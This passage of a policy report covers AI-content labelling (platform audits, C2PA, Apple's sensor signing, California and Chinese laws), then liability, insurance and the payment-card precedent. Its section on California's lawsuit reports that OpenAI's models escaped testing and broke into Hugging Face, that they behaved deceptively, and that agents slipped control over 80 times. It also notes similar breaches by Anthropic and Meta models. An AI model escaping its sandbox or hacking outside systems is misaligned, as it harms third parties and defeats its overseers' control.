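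Indicator's first audit, also in October 2025, was much larger. Over three weeks its staff published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, with 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

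Indicator repeated the audit in spring 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent, and was the only platform that had not improved. Results also depended on which tool made the file and which device was used to upload it, which is consistent with records disappearing at several steps.

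These tests were easy because the files came from companies that had promised to mark them, and nobody tried to remove the marks. The share of all AI-generated images that get a label is probably lower, because many come from tools that add no record.

A newer study supports the same conclusion, though it measures something different. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company's detector will have made mistakes, and the company benefits when undisclosed AI looks common. But even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be around one in a thousand. The study doesn't show whether the files had Content Credentials that Meta ignored or whether the advertisers never added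 any.

Asking a chatbot whether something is AI-made isn't a good substitute for a label. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most couldn't identify AI-made images, sound or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### Why members neglect their own standard

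Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee, but in Indicator's second audit it did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai site. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that the platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. Quinn may be biased, because his organisation promotes such standards, but no company has publicly named a technical obstacle that would explain the results. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has asked companies to name any such obstacle.

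Labelling AI videos mostly benefits viewers and people whose faces appear in fakes. A platform gains little from it, because it earns money from AI videos whether or not viewers know what they are. In *Remedies to identify videos made by AI*, Longo therefore considers the big platforms the main suspects in the failure of AI labels. Google and Meta also sell or promote AI generators, so a label that makes AI pictures less attractive could hurt both their platforms and their generators.

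Even a small drop in viewing would cost a platform more than the engineering. A hypothetical platform might earn $100 billion a year from advertising, with AI posts accounting for a fifth of viewing. If labels reduced viewing of those posts by 5 percent and people watched nothing else instead, the platform would lose about $1 billion a year. In practice, the loss would be much smaller because most people would see ads on other posts instead.

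It isn't clear that labels reduce viewing. Some earlier studies found that labels reduce engagement, while others found that they make people curious. In *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 videos from TikTok and YouTube Shorts and found that labelled TikTok videos had a higher median view count than unlabelled ones. The other differences were negligible.

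That finding only slightly weakens the platforms' commercial excuse. The videos came from searches for hashtags such as #aiart, so their viewers were often looking for AI content. Creators also applied most of TikTok's labels themselves, and those who label their videos may differ in other ways from those who don't. A platform could measure the label's effect by hiding it from a random half of viewers, and some have probably run that experiment without publishing it.

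Platforms also have reason to fear wrong labels. In 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata pointed to AI tools. Photographers, including former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching in Photoshop. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. A wrong label insults a customer in public, while a missing label rarely produces a complaint because few people know that it should have been there.

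Kuipers's YouTube data suggests that the problem is common. YouTube labelled videos more often than TikTok did, but many of those videos didn't meet its own criteria for a label. TikTok failed to label many videos that its guidelines covered.

A platform can also blame everyone else in the chain. In the example where each of four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, a platform that displayed every record it received would raise the share of labelled pictures only from 41 to 51 percent. A company that pays for perfect labels will still look careless if the generators and editors upstream lose the records. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that consistent labelling needs coordination that platforms seem "either unwilling or unable to undertake".

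But a platform controls both the upload and the feed, and handling both perfectly would raise the share to 64 percent. Indicator's first audit also found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label pictures from their own AI tools, failures they could hardly blame on another company. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". That explanation is simpler and fits these failures better than a lack of coordination does.

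X belonged to the coalition when it was called Twitter, but it left after Elon Musk bought it. Longo finds no public commitment from X to C2PA or to watermarks.

### Fakers can leave the record out

As with text watermarks, a person who wants to deceive can avoid Content Credentials by using a model that doesn't add them, and a screenshot removes any that exist. Since C2PA doesn't detect AI, a picture without a record might be a fake, an old holiday photo or a genuine news photo that has lost its metadata.

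Provenance records offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service or a competent fraudster, who can remove them. Supporters can answer that many misleading pictures start out as jokes or clickbait, made with popular apps by people who wouldn't bother to remove a record, and this seems plausible.

It is better to label real pictures as well as fake ones. The human rights group WITNESS, run by Sam Gregory, began building tools for verifiable photos about 15 years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. An activist who films an attack wants to prove that the video is genuine and so, unlike someone who makes a fake, has a reason to keep its provenance record.

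Some professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Leica can now write Content Credentials when they take a picture, and Google's Pixel 10 phone does so by default. These features are less common than the labels that AI generators add. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that the Z6III camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken.

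In September 2026, Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's main software can handle them. The phone adds one time stamp from shortly before the picture and another from after it, so viewers know the photographer took it between those times. If the photographer later wants a verified copy, Apple's servers check the signature, do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. The photographer can edit the ordinary copy freely and still produce the verified one if somebody challenges the picture.

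Apple (2026) criticises systems based on C2PA for signing the picture only after the phone's software has processed it. An attacker who takes over the software can change the picture first and get a valid signature for the altered version. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet. Gregory helped write C2PA's guiding principles, which makes the praise for an alternative somewhat more credible, though Apple had briefed Gregory before the launch.

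Signing at the sensor still doesn't prove that an event happened. Developers quoted by InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that a person can photograph a fake picture on a screen, and the sensor will correctly sign the resulting photo. Apple runs a private fraud check on the raw data, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether it tests for photographed screens. Apple's system also adds a format for platforms to read, when several barely handle the existing one.

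### Privacy and misread labels

A lasting record of where a picture came from is a danger to some photographers. A protester who films the police may not want the file to reveal the time, place and phone. C2PA lets people opt in and remove some details, such as location, but not all of them. The coalition concedes in its own study of possible harms that removed details "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments might abuse the system. The World Privacy Forum adds that companies can build products that ignore the standard's privacy advice.

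Engineering can meet much of this objection. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. The Pixel 10 achieves something similar within C2PA by signing each photo with a key it never reuses. Neither method helps if an employer or a government requires people to attach their names. Photographers without a record may also find that nobody believes them, which would make opting in less voluntary than it looks. The World Privacy Forum warns that software built on C2PA may count a missing record against a picture.

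When some AI-made pictures are labelled, viewers may trust whatever has no label. Suppose a feed shows 1,000 realistic pictures, of which AI made 300, and labels reach 41 percent of those, or 123. Of the 877 unlabelled pictures, 177 are still AI-made, so a viewer who assumes that unlabelled pictures are real will be wrong about one time in five. Without labels, the same assumption would be wrong three times in ten, so labels help, but only if they don't make the viewer more trusting.

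Accurate labels can also mislead, because many people will read "AI" as "false" even when a photographer only used AI to remove dust from a real picture. C2PA's assertions can distinguish a generated picture from an edited one, but viewers won't see the difference if a platform gives both the same label. Arosha Bandara of the Open University, who has studied labels with Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, told the Post that labels did inform people that content was fake. That supports making labels clearer and more consistent, but it does little to justify YouTube's practice of putting a notice behind a click.

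### Laws for generators, platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act addresses breaks in the provenance chain by imposing a separate legal duty at each stage. The legislature passed it in 2024, extended it to platforms and devices in 2025, and revised it again on 30 September 2026. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the rules for generators took effect on the same day as the EU's marking duty under Article 50, after California state senator Josh Becker worked with European lawmakers.

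| Start date | Who must act | Main duties for images, video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| **2 August 2026** | Companies whose AI generators are open to the public in California | Embed a hidden record that is very hard to remove, and offer a free tool for checking files |
| **1 January 2027** | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Look for records, show clearly whether AI made the content, let users inspect the record, and not knowingly strip it |
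| **1 January 2027** | Websites that offer other companies' AI generators | Stop knowingly offering generators that don't embed the record |
| **1 January 2028** | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a record by default in content from newly produced devices |

The law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. The September revision removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also dropped the requirement that generators offer users a visible label. Until January, California requires AI companies to embed a hidden record in each picture but doesn't require platforms to display it.

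The rule for platforms is the most important change because the tests found so many failures there, but it has gaps. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text, which prohibits platforms only from "knowingly" stripping records, and only "to the extent technically feasible". Platforms can ignore any format that doesn't work with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA should qualify, but Apple's format may not unless such a body adopts it or Apple makes it compatible. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections. If that refers to AB 2713, the summary is broader than the bill, which binds large platforms but not people who take screenshots.

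Penalties are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Only public authorities can sue. If a court treated a platform's failure to show labels as one continuing violation, a year of it would cost about $1.8 million, a negligible amount for a company the size of Meta. If the court instead counted each unlabelled post as a violation, a thousand posts would cost $5 million a day.

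Platforms did not fight the September changes the way chip makers fought location tracking. The committee's April analysis recorded no formal support for or opposition to AB 2713, and the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none. The bill responded to copyright owners, who worried that users would download films and pictures along with the records. Lawmakers solved this by letting users download the record alone. The lack of opposition is weak evidence of what platforms think of the duty itself, though, because they already faced it under the 2025 law.

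Indicator also mentions rules in India, South Korea and Vietnam. China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and apply to platforms as well as generators. Generators must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one on the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader says they used AI, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated.

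The Chinese and Californian rules differ most on pictures that have no provenance record and whose uploaders don't declare them as AI-generated. If a Chinese platform detects signs of AI in such a picture, it must mark the picture as suspected AI content. Californian platforms will have no such duty, so a screenshot will often be enough to avoid a label. The Chinese rule covers screenshots, but it relies on detectors that will wrongly flag some real photographs.

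## Liability, insurance and the precedent of payment cards

California's labelling law and the federal rule on rented chips require companies to take specific measures. Liability law lets a company choose its own precautions but can make it pay for harm it should have prevented. This can lead the company to adopt measures that no rule requires. It can also make the company wary of them, because they produce records and promises that a plaintiff can use in court.

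### The Learned Hand test

Most American claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Under his formula, an owner is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

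The invented AI company described earlier could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a theft by five percentage points. The theft would cost the company $400 million and other people $2 billion. The expected saving to other people alone is 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million, so the company fails Hand's test if it doesn't spend the money. If it also expects to pay for other people's losses, the precaution is worth $120 million to the company instead of $20 million, and it spends the $50 million.

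A company can be held liable for skipping a precaution even if its rivals skipped it too. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled in a case about two tugs that had lost barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews, but few tug companies supplied radios. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

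Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. For now, most plaintiffs suing over AI will have to prove negligence instead. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American courts should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris in unintended directions even when the crew makes no mistakes. Judges would then not have to decide which safeguards were reasonable while engineers still disagree about them. But Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, concedes that courts have traditionally kept this category for physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will apply strict liability to AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

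### Why the company may never pay

A victim normally has to show that the precaution would probably have prevented the harm, which can be impossible even when the company was clearly careless. Suppose the $50 million precaution would have cut the chance of theft from 20 percent to 15. If the company skips it and a theft happens, the chance that the precaution would have prevented that theft is only one in four. Every victim could lose for this reason, and the company would pay nothing. If the precaution would have cut the chance from 6 percent to 1, the victims would probably win, though the reduction is the same five percentage points.

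AI agents act on their own over many steps, which makes the cause of a harm harder to trace. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a "long, branching, partially opaque causal chain". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This works when the accident itself suggests carelessness, but a court has much less evidence when somebody steals a model and uses it in an attack two years later.

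Theft also makes it harder for victims to hold a model's developer liable. If a spy service steals a model and uses it against a hospital, the spy service did the damage. Courts often refuse to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime unless the first party should have foreseen the crime and had a duty to guard against it. Such a duty is easiest to argue when a company was holding something that belonged to the victim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a user sued OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel for failing to protect data about OpenAI users, which hackers obtained in November 2025. The hospital would have a weaker argument because the developer held nothing that belonged to it.

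A company also can't pay out more than it has. If the invented company had only $500 million available for claims, it could ignore the other $1.5 billion of the outsiders' losses. The precaution would then be worth 5 percent of $900 million, or $45 million, to the company, which would decline it again.

The precaution is worth buying only if the invented company expects to pay more than 30 percent of the outsiders' losses. Victims must both prove the cause and overcome the argument about the thief to be paid. If they have a separate, even chance of doing each, the company expects to pay only 25 percent.

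### When safety records become evidence

In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory publication that it carried but hadn't reviewed. Four years later, a state court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, largely because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. Screening posts therefore increased a service's legal risk until Congress removed this penalty in 1996, in the law known as Section 230.

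AI companies face a similar problem with monitoring. A log of suspicious attempts to copy model weights helps a security team, but it can also be evidence to a jury that managers knew of a danger and did too little. A company without a log can say it didn't know, although the definition of "knowledge" in export law is meant to rule out that excuse. Ignorance is also risky in a negligence case, since a court may decide that a careful company would have looked.

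Promises create a more direct risk. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. The framework must describe how the company secures its unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a security level (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that promises to stop state hackers but stops only criminals has broken the law, while one with the same security that promised only "appropriate" measures probably hasn't. This gives companies a reason to keep the vague wording that several of their frameworks already had.

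The law reduces the problem in some cases. American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because owners might otherwise leave the danger unrepaired. That rule doesn't cover records from before the accident. SB 53 also excuses false statements about safety if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets a set standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in injury and property lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal safe harbour for developers of AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, provided the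 developers publish details of their models.

The standard has to be demanding because companies will have little legal reason to exceed it. If a certificate required only a $10 million measure that cut the chance of theft by one percentage point, the invented company would buy that measure and skip the $50 million precaution.

### The law in December 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 it would withdraw the proposal. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* notes that the withdrawal made the EU's revised Product Liability Directive more important.

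Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and may also cover older products that are substantially updated after that date. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault, and products now include AI and other software. The law firm Reed Smith adds that failing to provide security updates can count as a defect and that companies can't exclude their liability by contract. EUbusiness reports that the directive also lightens victims' burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, which should help those who can't trace what an AI system did.

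The directive will do little to encourage measures against theft and spying, though. Only individuals can claim under it, and not for damage to property they use solely for work, so a power company attacked with a stolen model would get no compensation under the directive. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which would presumably cover a model stolen before its release. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that victims can still bring claims under national rules on contract or fault, but they would face the old difficulties of proof.

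American states have mostly avoided new liability. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable if their models caused or enabled serious harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most burdensome state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and traded away its liability provisions.

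Legislators also reduced the fines. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximums by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois chose the same figures as New York but is the first state to require outside audits, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains.

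| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | Developers must register by 1 January 2027 | 2027 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
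| **Outside audit** | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. The fuller duties in all three states fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is very little. If the hypothetical company were certain to pay $1 million for skipping the precaution, the precaution would be worth $21 million to it instead of $20 million.

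The state laws may matter more for the information they produce. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows officials to check it. SB 53 also preserves existing legal remedies, so a plaintiff could use a published risk assessment to show what a developer knew. Over time, these documents might give courts better estimates of the probabilities and losses that Hand's formula requires.

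But the reporting duties have large gaps. In California, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or some other catastrophic harm, so a developer needn't report that spies have copied a model if no such harm has followed. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July break-in at Hugging Face shows the need for stronger duties to share information.

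Congress might replace much of this. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The duty's effect would depend heavily on who could sue over a breach.

### California's suit against OpenAI

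Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

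Bonta's central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively. The state says OpenAI still tested them with safeguards removed, in an environment they could escape from, and missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

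OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

A win for California would make it easier for later plaintiffs to argue that developers should expect their own agents to break out of tests. It would not settle the matter, because a San Francisco trial court can't bind other courts, and a settlement might include no findings. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices, not negligence. A plaintiff in a negligence case would still have to identify a missing precaution and show that it would probably have prevented the break-in. Florida's attorney general included negligence and strict liability in a June suit over ChatGPT, according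 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that case concerns the public product.

Other legal routes are also difficult. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the federal computer-crime statute requires intent, and that no court has decided how to find intent when a program acts without a person directing it. Employers are normally liable for what their staff do at work, but Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston points out that models aren't employees (*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*). A new California law, AB 316, stops defendants from blaming the AI but still lets them argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury.

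Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has no plans to sue OpenAI over the break-in at his company, so without Bonta's suit the legal cost to OpenAI might have been small. Even without a ruling, the next developer will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen such a breach, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar breaches by their own models.

The suit also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were deceptive. Other companies could respond by making their safeguards match their promises, or by promising less.

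### What insurers can and won't do

Insurance can turn the remote prospect of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. If the invented company were liable for all $2 billion of the outsiders' losses, the precaution would reduce its expected claims by $100 million. An insurer that could verify the precaution could pass on much of that reduction as a lower premium. Insurers can also refuse to cover careless customers, as many cyber insurers have done since about 2021 with companies that lack multifactor login. Compulsory insurance would help when a company can't pay its claims, which is why American nuclear operators have to carry it.

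Insurers have instead been moving to limit their cover for AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount far lower. Even $300 million is less than a sixth of the outsiders' losses in the hypothetical theft.

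Ordinary cyber policies may not fill the gap. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) asks whether insurers will treat a break-in by an AI model as a traditional cyber event, since the one at Hugging Face involved no ransom demand or encrypted systems.

Insurers price risks from past claims, and there are few involving AI, so excluding AI from a policy doesn't show that they think it is especially dangerous. A rich developer without insurance still has a reason to be careful, because it would pay any damages itself, but it has no insurer to inspect its defences.

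### How chip cards reached American shops

Payment cards show that liability can get a security measure adopted when conditions are good. The magnetic strip on an old card always holds the same data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless for the next one. French banks had put chips in all their cards by the early 1990s, and Britain finished its switch in 2006, but most American shops were still swiping cards in 2015.

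The costs and benefits fell on different companies. Shops had to buy the new terminals, but the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit. The National Retail Federation, the shops' trade group, put the cost of switching at $30 billion or more, though it had an incentive to give a high estimate. Banks gained little from issuing more expensive cards that few shops could read.

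In 2011 Visa announced that it would change who paid for counterfeit card fraud, and the other big card networks followed. From 1 October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop's bank bore the loss and usually passed it on to the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal but the customer's bank hadn't issued a chip card, the customer's bank paid. The networks could make this change through their contracts, without a law. A shop could keep its old terminal if it was willing to bear the fraud losses, which made sense for a café that saw a fake card once in ten years but not for an electronics shop that saw one every week.

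Visa counted about 392,000 American shops accepting chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million four years later, or about 80 percent of storefronts. At shops that had switched, counterfeit fraud on Visa cards was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The liability shift was one cause of the switch, and another was the theft of 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target by hackers in late 2013, which frightened shops and banks.

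Replacing the card reader in a petrol pump costs far more than replacing one on a shop counter, so the card networks gave petrol stations until 2017 and then postponed the date twice, to April 2021. Many stations also put off the work. Shops used the same technology, so the later deadline and the higher cost are the most likely reasons for the delay.

Total card fraud did not fall at first. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud dropped from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud in online and other remote purchases rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, but criminals also moved to remote purchases, which the chip didn't protect. Some small grocers sued the card networks in 2016, complaining that they had bought chip terminals and were paying for fraud while they waited for the networks to certify the terminals.

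AI companies would be much harder to influence this way. Card fraud happened millions of times a year, so a shop could estimate next year's losses from last year's, whereas an AI developer has almost no record of stolen models. Every fraudulent purchase also had an exact price, but nobody can say how much harm a convincing fake video does to the public. The card networks' records showed which card and terminal a criminal had used, so the networks could assign the loss without a trial. The banks and shops had also all agreed to the networks' rules, while most people a stolen model might harm have no contract with its developer.

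Chip exports come closest to the conditions that worked for payment cards. A chipmaker could require a distributor to deposit, say, $30,000 per chip and forfeit the deposit on any chip it can't account for a year later. Nobody would have to prove what a smuggled chip had done in China, because the contract would set the penalty in advance and location checks or inspections could show how many chips were missing.
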